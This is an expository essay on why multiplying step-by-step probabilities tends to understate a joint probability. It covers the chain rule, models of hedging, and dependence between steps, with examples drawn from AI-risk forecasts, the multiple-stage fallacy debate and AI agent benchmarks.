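# Why multiplying step-by-step probabilities tends to give an answer that is too low

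## Multiplying the probabilities of steps, and what makes the product biased

Forecasters often estimate the chance of a complicated event by splitting it into steps that all have to happen, giving each step a probability, and multiplying. The method appeals most where there are no past cases to count, as with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Their product is 5.1 percent. He reported it as a chance of about 5 percent that by 2070 AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. (By May 2022 he had raised his estimate above 10 percent.)

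A number reached in this way is a *chained product*. Critics of the method think chained products tend to come out too low because people shade each probability toward the middle of the scale and judge each step on its own, even when success at the earlier steps would make that step more likely. The multiplication itself is sound, but both habits affect the numbers that go into it.

### The chain rule

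Write P(B|A) for the probability of B given that A has happened. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). For three steps, the chain rule of probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

If we replace the two conditional terms with their definitions, the right-hand side becomes P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]. Everything cancels except P(A and B and C). The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) extends the same substitution to any number of variables.

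The derivation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to tell when AI systems that act over many steps deserve trust, calls the product of conditional probabilities "exact regardless of dependence among step outcomes". The formula requires only that the earlier steps be possible, since otherwise the later conditional probabilities are undefined. Rejecting an estimate merely because it was made by multiplying probabilities would therefore itself be a fallacy. If the product is wrong about the chance that all the steps happen, at least one of the probabilities multiplied is wrong.

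The rule also gives a quick test for wrong probabilities. Splitting a step in two cannot change the correct product, because the two new conditional probabilities multiply to the old one. For example, a step with probability 0.81 might become two steps with probability 0.90 each. If an estimator's answer keeps falling as they divide the argument into more steps, at least one of their probabilities is wrong.

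### Three numbers for each step

Suppose a village plans a two-day fête and needs both days to be dry. In the village's records, using illustrative figures, 70 of every 100 Saturdays were dry, and so were 70 of every 100 Sundays. Dry weather tends to last, and both days were dry on 56 of every 100 weekends.

The *unconditional probability* of a dry Sunday, p, is 0.70, whatever the weather on Saturday. The *conditional probability*, q, is the chance of a dry Sunday given that Saturday was dry, which is 56 out of 70, or 0.80. Saturday has no earlier step, so its p and q are both 0.70. The chain rule uses q, giving 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, which matches the records. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities instead gives 0.49, which is too low. Here q is above p because a dry Saturday makes a dry Sunday more likely, which is called *positive dependence*. When success at one step makes success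 at the next less likely, q is below p, and multiplying unconditional probabilities gives a product that is too high.

The organiser writes down a further number, the *stated probability*, s. She may have thought about Saturday correctly, arrived at 0.80, and then written 0.75 because 0.80 felt bold. This is *hedging*, which means stating a probability closer to the middle of the scale than one's evidence supports. A chained product is always a product of stated probabilities, whatever the estimator meant by them.

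### What would make a stated probability correct

Calibration is the usual standard for judging whether 0.75 is too low. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains it with counts. About 60 of every 100 events that a forecaster puts at 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of every 100 that she puts at 0.9. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because someone who forecasts the average frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

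Calibration is judged over a set of cases, and for a chain the choice of set matters a great deal. An organiser who gives every Sunday a 0.70 chance of being dry is calibrated over all Sundays if 70 percent of them are dry. She is not calibrated over the Sundays that follow a dry Saturday, because 80 percent of those are dry. Höltgen proves a general result for a forecaster who is calibrated on "A and B" and also on B. She is calibrated on A over the cases in which B happens only if her probability for A given B equals her probability for "A and B" divided by her probability for B. This ratio is the definition of conditional probability, which therefore follows from requiring calibration.

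A person can therefore be calibrated on each step separately and still get a badly wrong product. Lin and colleagues show this with one flip of a fair coin that decides two steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a probability of one half and the product is one quarter, but the true chance that both succeed is one half. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still one quarter, but the true chance is zero.

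A catastrophe by 2070 either happens or does not, so nobody can count how often such things follow a forecast of 5 percent. People disagree about what a probability means in a case like this, and *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reviews nine conceptions. *Objective Probability* (2013) sets out the view that the evidence fixes the number, and that any rational person with that evidence ought to hold exactly that number. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) explains the personal view, on which a probability is one individual's degree of belief. The only requirement is *coherence*, meaning that the numbers a person gives to related propositions obey the laws of probability. Höltgen attributes the quality of a forecast to the method behind it. One judges the method by its calibration over many cases, and a good record gives some reason, though perhaps a small one, to trust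 it on a single new case.

A workable definition that draws on all of these is that the correct probability of a one-off event is the one a coherent, well-calibrated judge would give on the same evidence. She is coherent if her probabilities for the steps and for the whole obey the chain rule, and well calibrated if events in her past predictions happened about as often as her probabilities implied. Two such judges can weigh the same evidence differently, and on a question like Carlsmith's they might give very different probabilities, so the definition doesn't always give a single answer. But it is enough to show that some inputs are wrong. For example, an organiser who knows that dry days cluster but still multiplies 0.70 by 0.70 contradicts her own beliefs, whichever theory of probability is right.

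### The understatement factor

A convenient measure of the error is the *understatement factor*: the correct joint probability divided by the chained product. A factor of 2 means that the correct figure is twice the product, and a factor below 1 means that the product is too high. Both quantities are products over the same steps, so the factor is a product as well:

understatement factor = (q₁/s₁) × (q₂/s₂) × … × (qₙ/sₙ)

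For the fête, with Saturday stated correctly at 0.70, the factor depends only on what the organiser writes for Sunday (arithmetic for illustration):

| Stated for Sunday | How she got there | Chained product | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | correct conditional probability | 0.560 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | conditional probability, hedged | 0.525 | 1.07 |
| 0.70 | unconditional probability | 0.490 | 1.14 |
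| 0.65 | unconditional probability, hedged | 0.455 | 1.23 |

With 0.65 she has made both mistakes, and the factor of 1.23 is the product of their effects. Ignoring Saturday contributes 0.80/0.70, about 1.14, and hedging contributes 0.70/0.65, about 1.08. Lin and colleagues separate the same two components, using differences instead of the ratios in the fête example, and observe that the two can have opposite signs. Too much confidence at each step can therefore hide the effect of ignoring dependence.

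Relative errors multiply, so their logarithms add. If each of six steps should be 1.1 times as high as stated, each adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm of the factor. The total is 0.57, which corresponds to a factor of 1.77. A step that the estimator overstates by the same ratio subtracts 0.095 and cancels one of the others. Ratios also explain why equal slips in percentage points do unequal damage. Writing 0.90 for 0.95 raises the factor by less than 6 percent, while writing 0.10 for 0.15 raises it by half. (These figures too are arithmetic for illustration.)

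The correct joint probability is usually unknown outside toy examples, but tests of software agents come close to measuring it. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on long sequences of requests to software services, in which later requests depend on earlier ones. The model gpt-5.5 passed single segments 94.9 percent of the time on average. If segments failed independently, it would pass twenty in a row about 35 percent of the time. It did so 72.7 percent of the time, so multiplying gives an answer that is too low by a factor of roughly 2.1. The error per step is small, since an average pass rate of 98.4 percent for each segment, given that the model had passed the earlier ones, would explain the whole difference.

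Part of the gap comes from the grading, according to the benchmark's paper. The benchmark grades a chain on its final answer, its final state and only those earlier results that later ones depend on, so a run can pass despite an intermediate error that would have failed a segment tested alone. To that extent, the 35 percent and the 72.7 percent are probabilities of different events, and the factor of 2.1 overstates the effect of dependence.

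### Yudkowsky's list

The complaint about chained products owes its usual name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a short text prompted by the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a pattern in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies, and arrives at a small number. He found these problems in it:

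- People multiply unconditional probabilities, although every later stage calls for the assumption that all the earlier ones went through.
- People who know this still update too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes one's beliefs less than watching him win them.
- People overlook alternative routes, so that some of the listed stages need not happen at all.
- People give middling probabilities. With enough stages, anyone can then drive the product toward zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more of them.

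Three of these are errors in s. Someone who multiplies unconditional probabilities states p instead of q, and someone who updates too little states a number between p and q. Hedging with middling probabilities lowers s for a likely step but raises it for a step whose conditional probability is below one half. The product therefore tends to be too low, but it can be too high, depending on the steps.

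Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason in this style does not follow from his list of mistakes. A commenter under the reposted text asked whether the fallacy lies in breaking an event into stages or in making those mistakes. Yudkowsky had called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities was conditional on nothing earlier in his list of steps having gone wrong. He had also tried to adjust for what those earlier successes would imply. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

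He conceded that it is really hard to absorb a surprise one has only imagined, and he took this as a reason to trust such predictions less. He also conceded that the catch-all "other" categories in his first version had added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. Middling probabilities are a problem in a concrete case because each catch-all can look reasonable even when their sum does not.

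Kaufman supports the method with the example of conversion funnels, the series of steps from first contact to purchase that businesses use to predict sales. He reports that multiplying estimates for each step does much better there than guessing the overall rate. Funnels are a somewhat favorable case, because a business can often observe q, the share of people reaching one step who go on to the next, while someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented event has to imagine it. Carlsmith, who lists several of Yudkowsky's worries next to his own estimate, warns, however, that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide how many things have to go right, and that some outcomes do require many.

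### Alternative routes

Overlooked routes differ from the other problems on the list because they leave the product unbiased. Suppose the village could move the fête into a hall, and the hall is free on a quarter of the weekends with any rain. The chance of two dry days is still 0.56, and an organiser who gives that figure has an understatement factor of exactly 1. But the chance that the fête takes place is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.25, or 0.67 (again arithmetic for illustration). To get from the first probability to the second, she has to add the probability that the fête takes place even though some step fails. More careful conditioning or bolder numbers would not help.

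Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds, because AI systems could cause the same kind of catastrophe without every premise being true. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two to cover such scenarios. Some omissions matter more than others. Kaufman left physical revival out of his cryonics model because he put its chance of success below 0.1 percent, and if he was right, leaving it out barely lowered his estimate.

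An incomplete description of the event can also make an estimate too high. Suppose the fête has no hall to fall back on and needs a council licence, which the organiser forgets to list. Then 0.56 is still the correct probability of two dry days, but it is too high as the probability that the fête goes ahead.

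## How small hedges on each step compound

Suppose an estimator has conditioned every step properly on the steps before it, so that hedging is her only mistake. Take n steps that all have the same correct value q, and let her state s for each. The correct joint probability is qⁿ and her chained product is sⁿ, so the product is off by a factor of (s/q)ⁿ. The understatement factor is the same ratio turned over, (q/s)ⁿ. Because n is an exponent, a ratio close to 1 can still do a lot of damage (arithmetic for illustration):

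| Correct value q | Stated value s | Steps | Correct answer | Chained product | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 3 | 86% | 51% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 6 | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 10 | 60% | 11% | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 | 73% | 51% | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 6 | 53% | 26% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 35% | 11% | 3.2 |

Stating each step's probability as 0.80 when it should be 0.95 roughly halves the product every four steps. Stating 0.80 instead of 0.90 roughly halves it every six steps, and stating 0.90 instead of 0.95, which many people would regard as rounding, halves it after about 13.

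An estimator who is underconfident about each step becomes overconfident that the chain as a whole will fail. In the six-step chain where each step has a 0.95 chance of holding, an estimator who is too cautious about every step ends up fairly sure that something will fail, when the chain will probably hold. Commenters under Yudkowsky's text disagreed about whether the fallacy involves too much confidence or too little. Both descriptions fit, the first for the product and the second for the steps.

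Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which hedging makes disaster look too likely. Someone asks whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, splits the question into single years, and gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99 percent chance of survival. The result is a 63 percent chance of extinction over the century. If the correct figure for each year were, say, 99.9 percent, the chance of extinction would be about 9.5 percent. The product is again too low, but because it is the probability of survival, the estimate of extinction is too high. Hedging on each item in a long list of alternative ways to fail has the same effect.

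### Three models of hedging

Using the same ratio for every step is a simplification. Someone who hedges probably adjusts a step at 0.99 differently from a step at 0.70, and those differences affect the size of the error.

The crudest rule is a *ceiling*, such as "never above 80 percent". The stated value is then the smaller of q and 0.80. A ceiling leaves moderate probabilities unchanged but sharply lowers near-certainties, so 0.81 and 0.99 both become 0.80.

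*Linear shrinkage* mixes the correct value with one half:

s = (1 − w)q + w/2

Here w is the weight on one half. With w = 0.2, a correct 0.90 becomes 0.82 and a correct 0.10 becomes 0.18. The formula has some support in psychology. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed possibility the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. For a step that either happens or doesn't, this prior is one half. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a linear combination of the support for an event and a prior belief.

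Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, derive the same straight line from noise in memory, without assuming that people want to sound modest. They suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered episodes and misread each episode with some small probability d. If 90 of 100 remembered episodes contain the event and d is 0.1, the person on average correctly counts 81 of the 90 and wrongly counts 1 of the other 10, for a total of 82. In general, the average estimate is P + d − 2dP, which is linear shrinkage with w = 2d.

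Costello and Watts's model also gives a reason to expect errors from multiplication in particular. It assumes the same d for every kind of event, including combinations of events. So a person who judges a whole six-step chain at once, when the correct answer is 53.1 percent, says 52.5 percent on average. A person with the same memory who judges each step separately, when the correct answer for each is 90 percent, and then multiplies gets about 30 percent (arithmetic for illustration). The noise cancels in some other combinations of estimates. Costello and Watts added people's estimates for A and for B, subtracted their estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B", and found averages close to the zero that probability theory requires. The errors don't cancel in a product of likely steps, because every factor is too low.

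*Log-odds shrinkage* works on a different scale. The log-odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)). They are zero at one half and grow without limit as q approaches 1. Hedging then means multiplying the log-odds by some number c below 1, which is equivalent to:

s = qᶜ / (qᶜ + (1 − q)ᶜ)

A probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.197. Multiplying the log-odds by c = 1/√3, about 0.577, gives 1.269, which corresponds to odds of about 3.56 to 1 and a probability of 0.78. In this example, which is again only arithmetic for illustration, six such steps multiply to 23 percent instead of the 53 percent that six steps at 0.90 would give.

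The factor 1/√3 comes from Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built from language models. They multiply the system's log-odds by √3 to undo its hedging, a correction known as *extremizing*. They take √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, where an aggregator averages the forecasts of several experts and then moves the average away from the prior, the value expected before hearing from any expert. The multiplier behind their worst-case guarantee approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. It applies on the ordinary scale rather than to log-odds, and it is meant to combine the experts' separate pieces of information, not to correct one person's hedging.

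So 1/√3 is a convenient number for a worked example, not a constant of human judgement, though it may be about the right size. In tests by Alur and colleagues, the multiplier that gave the most accurate results was 1.72 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 2.27 for the AI system. But both sets of forecasts pooled many judgements, so these multipliers reflect hedging as well as the effect that Neyman and Roughgarden studied.

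The models differ most for steps that are nearly certain. The table gives the product of six equal steps under each, with the stated value for one step in brackets (arithmetic for illustration):

| Correct value of each step | Correct answer | Ceiling at 0.80 | Linear, w = 0.2 | Log-odds, c = 1/√3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 94% | 26% (0.80) | 50% (0.89) | 66% (0.93) |
| 0.95 | 74% | 26% (0.80) | 40% (0.86) | 37% (0.85) |
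| 0.90 | 53% | 26% (0.80) | 30% (0.82) | 23% (0.78) |
| 0.70 | 12% | 12% (0.70) | 8% (0.66) | 6% (0.62) |

The difference matters when an argument includes nearly trivial steps. Under log-odds shrinkage, a step with probability 1 stays at 1, so adding it doesn't change the product. Under linear shrinkage with w = 0.2 it drops to 0.90, and under the ceiling it drops to 0.80, so adding obviously true steps can make the product very low.

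Alur and colleagues give two illustrations of how language models hedge. An event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6, and an event that is certain often gets 0.95. Linear shrinkage can't produce both, because a weight large enough to turn 0.85 into 0.6 would also reduce a certainty to 0.64. Log-odds shrinkage with a multiplier of about 0.23 can, since it turns 0.85 into 0.6 and odds of roughly 300,000 to 1 into 19 to 1, which is a forecast of 0.95. These were examples, not measurements, so the fit is only weak evidence for the log-odds model, and it would take experiments to find out how much people and machines really hedge. But hedging that strong would cause a large error in a chain of steps. Six steps at 0.85 multiply to 38 percent, while six at 0.6 multiply to 4.7 percent, which is too low by a factor of 8.

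### Complete hedging, and a limit on the error

If w is 1, or c is 0, the estimator writes 0.5 for every step whatever the evidence. The product then depends only on how many steps someone chose to list. For n steps it is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps, 1.6 percent for six, about 0.1 percent for ten, and roughly one in a million for twenty.

Nate Silver forecast Trump's chance of winning the nomination by listing six stages and giving each 50 percent, which multiplies to 2 percent after rounding. It is unclear whether he was hedging, because a person can have good reasons for thinking that a step is a coin flip. Yudkowsky notes that once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. That is roughly equivalent to 90 percent for one stage and 80 percent for the other.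 Yudkowsky argues that anyone who had written those two numbers in advance would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know the research on overconfidence.

The gap between 25 and 74 percent can't be attributed to hedging alone, because market prices by then reflected months of news that Silver didn't have. Some of the gap may also come from failing to condition on the early victories.

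There is a limit, however, to how much hedging can lower the answer. The correct probability is at most 1, so the chained product is too low by a factor of at most 1 divided by that product. A chained product of 50 percent can be too low by a factor of at most 2, even if every step was certain. Six steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.262, so the factor is at most about 3.8. Six steps at 0.5 allow a factor of up to 64.

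A tighter limit applies if hedging is the only error and it moves numbers toward one half without crossing it. The correct value for a step stated below one half is then even lower, so that step can't make the product too low. Only steps stated at one half or above can, so the product is too low by a factor of at most 1 divided by the product of those steps. For example, steps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 multiply to 0.144. The general limit is 1/0.144, or about 6.9, but hedging alone could make the product too low by a factor of at most 1/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.4.

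### Splitting a step lowers a hedged product

Splitting a step into smaller steps doesn't change the correct product, but it lowers the product of the hedged estimates. For example, suppose a step has a correct probability of 0.81, and hedging multiplies the log-odds of each estimate by c = 1/√3. As a single step, the hedged estimate is 0.70. If the step is split into two equal steps of 0.90, each is hedged to 0.78, and their product is 0.61. Four equal steps give 0.51 and eight give 0.39. The correct probability is 0.81 in every case, but the hedged product approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

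This is true of any split and not just of equal halves. Let the two parts have correct conditional values a and b, and write A = (1 − a)/a and B = (1 − b)/b for the odds against each. The odds against both parts happening are then A + B + AB. Log-odds shrinkage raises odds to the power c, so 1 divided by the stated probability is:

- for the single step, 1 + (A + B + AB)ᶜ
- for the two parts multiplied, (1 + Aᶜ)(1 + Bᶜ) = 1 + Aᶜ + Bᶜ + (AB)ᶜ

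When c is between 0 and 1, a sum raised to the power c is smaller than the sum of its terms each raised to that power. The second expression is therefore larger than the first, and the product of the two hedged parts is smaller, unless one of the parts is certain. The same result holds for linear shrinkage with any w above zero. With a ceiling, splitting lowers the result when at least one part is above the ceiling and otherwise has no effect.

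Yudkowsky worries about motivated sceptics who list extra stages, but analysts acting in good faith can also produce an estimate that is too low. If two analysts agreed about all the evidence and hedged each step by the same rule, the one who divided the analysis into more steps would publish the lower number.

### When hedging makes the product too high

Linear and log-odds shrinkage pull a probability toward one half from either side, so they raise any step whose correct value is below one half. Correct values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 multiply to 9.0 percent. Linear shrinkage with w = 0.2 turns them into 0.86, 0.86 and 0.18, which multiply to 13.3 percent. Log-odds shrinkage with c = 1/√3 gives 15.7 percent. Under the ceiling the answer is 6.4 percent, because a ceiling only ever lowers a step. (All of this is arithmetic for illustration.)

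The one unlikely step outweighs the two likely ones. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.18 multiplies the product by 1.8, while lowering each likely step from 0.95 to 0.86 divides the product by only 1.10. The chain would need six steps at 0.95 to cancel the effect of the one at 0.10.

For linear shrinkage there is a fairly simple condition for the sign. Each step changes the product by a factor of

s/q = 1 + w(1/(2q) − 1)

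If the bracketed terms for all the steps add up to zero or less, which happens when the average of 1/q is 2 or less, hedging cannot make the product too high, whatever the value of w. If the average is above 2, as in the example above, where it is about 4, a small amount of hedging makes the product too high, but a large amount can still make it too low. For example, correct values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 multiply to 18 percent. Hedging with w = 0.2 raises the product to 19 percent, but complete hedging lowers it to 12.5 percent.

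One half is the dividing line only if people think of a step as a yes-or-no question. If they see three possible outcomes, the ignorance prior is one third, and a correct probability of 0.40 with w = 0.2 falls to 0.39 instead of rising to 0.42. *Probabilistic Inference* allows for this with a version of the log-odds model that has one parameter for the strength of the pull and another for the point toward which probabilities move. That point can be anywhere on the scale.

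The chain that Harms criticises is a good test of whether hedging explains a low number. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligent AI. The blogger divided the route to catastrophe into five stages and in effect gave them probabilities of 90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 percent, which multiply to 2.6 percent. Harms thinks this is far too optimistic and accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy, including its use of middling probabilities.

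But three of the five numbers are below one half, so hedging toward one half would have raised them. As an illustration, suppose the blogger had hedged all five by log-odds shrinkage with c = 1/√3. Undoing it gives roughly 98, 19, 19, 33 and 92 percent, and the product falls to 1.0 percent. Even if he had hedged only on the two likely stages, and both were certain, the product would be only 3.6 percent. Hedging toward one half therefore can't be why 2.6 percent is too low, if it is too low. Harms needs to argue that the blogger's estimates of 30, 30 and 40 percent are wrong on the evidence, or that the blogger overlooked other routes to catastrophe, and Harms spends most of his essay arguing for claims of this kind. The blogger agrees that enough stages and "faux modesty" about each can make almost any event sound improbable, but says that he conditioned explicitly on the earlier stages.

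### Random error is different

An estimator can also make errors that are not biased up or down. Suppose the correct probability for each step is 0.7 and she is equally likely to write 0.5 or 0.9. Her errors average out to zero. If her errors at different steps are independent, the product of her estimates is exactly right on average, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. For two steps, her possible products are 0.25, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.81, and their mean is 0.49, which is 0.7 squared.

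The median, though, is 0.45. With six steps, the correct answer is 11.8 percent and the median is 9.1 percent. In this illustrative arithmetic, about two-thirds of her attempts come out too low, and a few high ones, up to 53 percent, bring the average up to the correct answer. The median is low because a slip down and an equal slip up do not cancel in a product. Writing 0.5 for 0.7 cuts the product by 29 percent and writing 0.9 raises it by 29 percent, but one slip of each kind leaves it 8 percent too low.

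*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a more extreme example, about why we see no alien civilizations. It multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. Each averages 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion. The median of the product, calculated from the paper's assumptions, is much lower, at about one in 11 billion.

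Whether the mean or the median matters depends on the question. For a single star, multiplying the averages gives the right answer, one in a billion. For a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the resulting average of 100 stars with intelligent life is misleading because it suggests that an empty galaxy is almost impossible. Sandberg and colleagues found an empty galaxy in 21 percent of their simulations, because the same unknown factors apply to every star and their product is often tiny. A chained estimate of a one-off event is like the single-star case, so uncertainty about the inputs is no reason to adjust the product, provided that the inputs are correct averages and their uncertainties are independent.

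*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives how much random error a decomposed estimate inherits from its components, and compares this with the error of judging the whole event directly. Averaging many people's estimates reduces random error. If a hundred people make independent, unbiased errors at every step, the mean of their products will be close to correct, although the median will still tend to be too low. Averaging doesn't help if they all hedge by the same rule, because the mean is then as far off as each person's product.

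Random error and hedging are hard to separate in practice, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. If the correct value for a step is 0.99, an estimate can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by as many as 99, so any error larger than one point must be downward. The same thing happens in Costello and Watts's memory model. An episode that contains the event is as likely to be misread as one that doesn't, so when nearly all the episodes contain the event, nearly all the misreadings lower the count. Random error within a judgement can therefore appear as hedging in the stated probability.

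## Multiplying unconditional probabilities when the steps are positively dependent

If one toss of a fair coin decides two steps, and both succeed on heads, each step has a probability of 1/2 and multiplying gives 1/4. The correct answer is 1/2, because the second step is certain once the first has succeeded. The product is too low by a factor of 2 even if the estimator hasn't hedged either probability.

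Few arguments contain steps as tightly linked as that. With looser links, the error depends on how strong the links are, how likely the steps are and how many steps there are. To isolate this error, suppose the estimator always states the correct unconditional probability, so that s equals p. The understatement factor is then the product of the ratios q/p.

### Two steps

Give each step a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The covariance of the two scores is P(both succeed) − p₁p₂, which is exactly the amount by which the product falls short. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives their correlation, ρ. Rearranging gives a formula that Lin and colleagues use for two-step tasks:

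joint probability = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

For the single coin, ρ is 1 and each square root is 1/2, so the formula adds 1/4 to the product of 1/4.

If both steps have the same p, the formula simplifies to q = p + ρ(1−p). Success at the first step then moves the second step's probability a fraction of the way from p to 1, and that fraction is the correlation ρ. In the village's weather records, a dry Saturday raises the chance of a dry Sunday from 0.70 to 0.80, a third of the way to 1, so the correlation is 1/3.

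The table gives the correct joint probability for two equally likely steps, with the understatement factor in brackets (arithmetic for illustration):

| Correlation ρ | Both p = 0.2 | Both p = 0.5 | Both p = 0.8 | Both p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% (1.00) | 25.0% (1.00) | 64.0% (1.00) | 90.3% (1.00) |
| 0.1 | 5.6% (1.40) | 27.5% (1.10) | 65.6% (1.03) | 90.7% (1.01) |
| 0.3 | 8.8% (2.20) | 32.5% (1.30) | 68.8% (1.08) | 91.7% (1.02) |
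| 0.5 | 12.0% (3.00) | 37.5% (1.50) | 72.0% (1.13) | 92.6% (1.03) |
| 1 | 20.0% (5.00) | 50.0% (2.00) | 80.0% (1.25) | 95.0% (1.05) |

The same correlation causes a much larger underestimate when the steps are unlikely. A step with a probability of 0.95 can't become much more likely, whatever happened before it.

If the two steps have different probabilities of success, their correlation can't reach 1. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, both steps can succeed at most half the time. The product is 0.45, so the largest possible correlation is 1/3. A correlation that looks modest may therefore be the highest possible for those two steps.

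The covariance raises the chance that both steps fail by the same amount as it raises the chance that both succeed. Multiplying the failure rates of a system's safeguards therefore makes the system look safer than it is. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two AI agents fail together when one hands its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed, and the correlation was 0.92. Each copy succeeded about 61 percent of the time. Multiplying gives a 37 percent chance that both succeed and a 15 percent chance that both fail, but the two-step formula gives 59 and 37 percent. Multiplying therefore underestimates the chance of a double failure by a factor of about 2.4.

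### Longer chains

For a chain of n steps, Lin and colleagues prove an exact formula for the error:

correct joint probability − chained product = the sum, for k from 2 to n, of (q₁ × … × qₖ₋₁) × (qₖ − pₖ) × (pₖ₊₁ × … × pₙ)

The formula comes from correcting the product of the unconditional probabilities one step at a time. The first step needs no correction, because no step comes before it and so q₁ equals p₁. Replacing p₂ with q₂, then p₃ with q₃, and so on turns the product into the correct joint probability. Each replacement changes the product by the gap q − p for that step, multiplied by the probabilities of all the other steps, which are conditional for earlier steps and unconditional for later ones. Adding up these changes gives the formula. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*, because the intermediate products cancel.

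Suppose the village adds a Monday to its fête, and Mondays are dry 70 percent of the time overall but 85 percent of the time after two dry days. The organiser multiplies 0.70 three times and gets 0.343. Using 0.80 for Sunday, the probability after a dry Saturday, raises the result by 0.049 to 0.392. Using 0.85 for Monday raises it by another 0.084 to 0.476, which is 1.39 times the organiser's figure.

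Each gap also has a closed form. Write R for the probability that all the steps before step k succeed, and ρₖ for the correlation between success at step k and success at all of those earlier steps. Then:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1−pₖ)) √((1−R)/R)

To derive the closed form, we treat "all earlier steps succeeded" as a single event with probability R. The chance that this event happens and step k succeeds is R × qₖ. If the two were independent, it would be R × pₖ, so their covariance is R × (qₖ − pₖ). By the definition of correlation, the covariance is also ρₖ√(pₖ(1−pₖ))√(R(1−R)). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by R gives the closed form. For the fête, ρ is 0.33 on Sunday and 0.37 on Monday.

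The order of the steps makes no difference to the joint probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues write the same error as a sum of covariances between each step and the success of all the *later* steps, and get the same total. An estimator can therefore take the steps in whichever order makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge, as long as she conditions each step on all the steps she has already counted.

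### Why a weak correlation matters more late in a chain

The last factor in the closed form, √((1−R)/R), grows as R, the probability that all the earlier steps succeed, falls. It is 1/3 when R is 90 percent, 1 when R is 50 percent, and 3 when R is 10 percent. With the same correlation and the same p, the gap is nine times as large when R is 10 percent as when it is 90 percent.

A step's unconditional probability, p, is an average over cases where every earlier step has succeeded and cases where at least one has failed. Near the start of a chain of likely steps, nearly all cases are of the first kind, so p must be close to q, the step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Near the end of a long chain, an earlier step has failed in most cases, so the estimator's p mainly reflects cases in which the step no longer matters.

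Take six steps with p = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.1 between each step and the success of all the earlier ones (arithmetic for illustration):

| Step | Chance that all earlier steps succeed | Unconditional p | Conditional q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 65.6% | 0.800 | 0.829 |
| 4 | 54.4% | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 45.5% | 0.800 | 0.844 |
| 6 | 38.4% | 0.800 | 0.851 |

The correct joint probability is 32.7 percent, but multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 26.2 percent, which is too low by a factor of 1.25. The gap between the conditional and unconditional probabilities is two and a half times as large at the sixth step as at the second. The sixth step also adds more to the total error, about 1.9 percentage points compared with 0.7 for the second, even though the chain often fails before reaching it.

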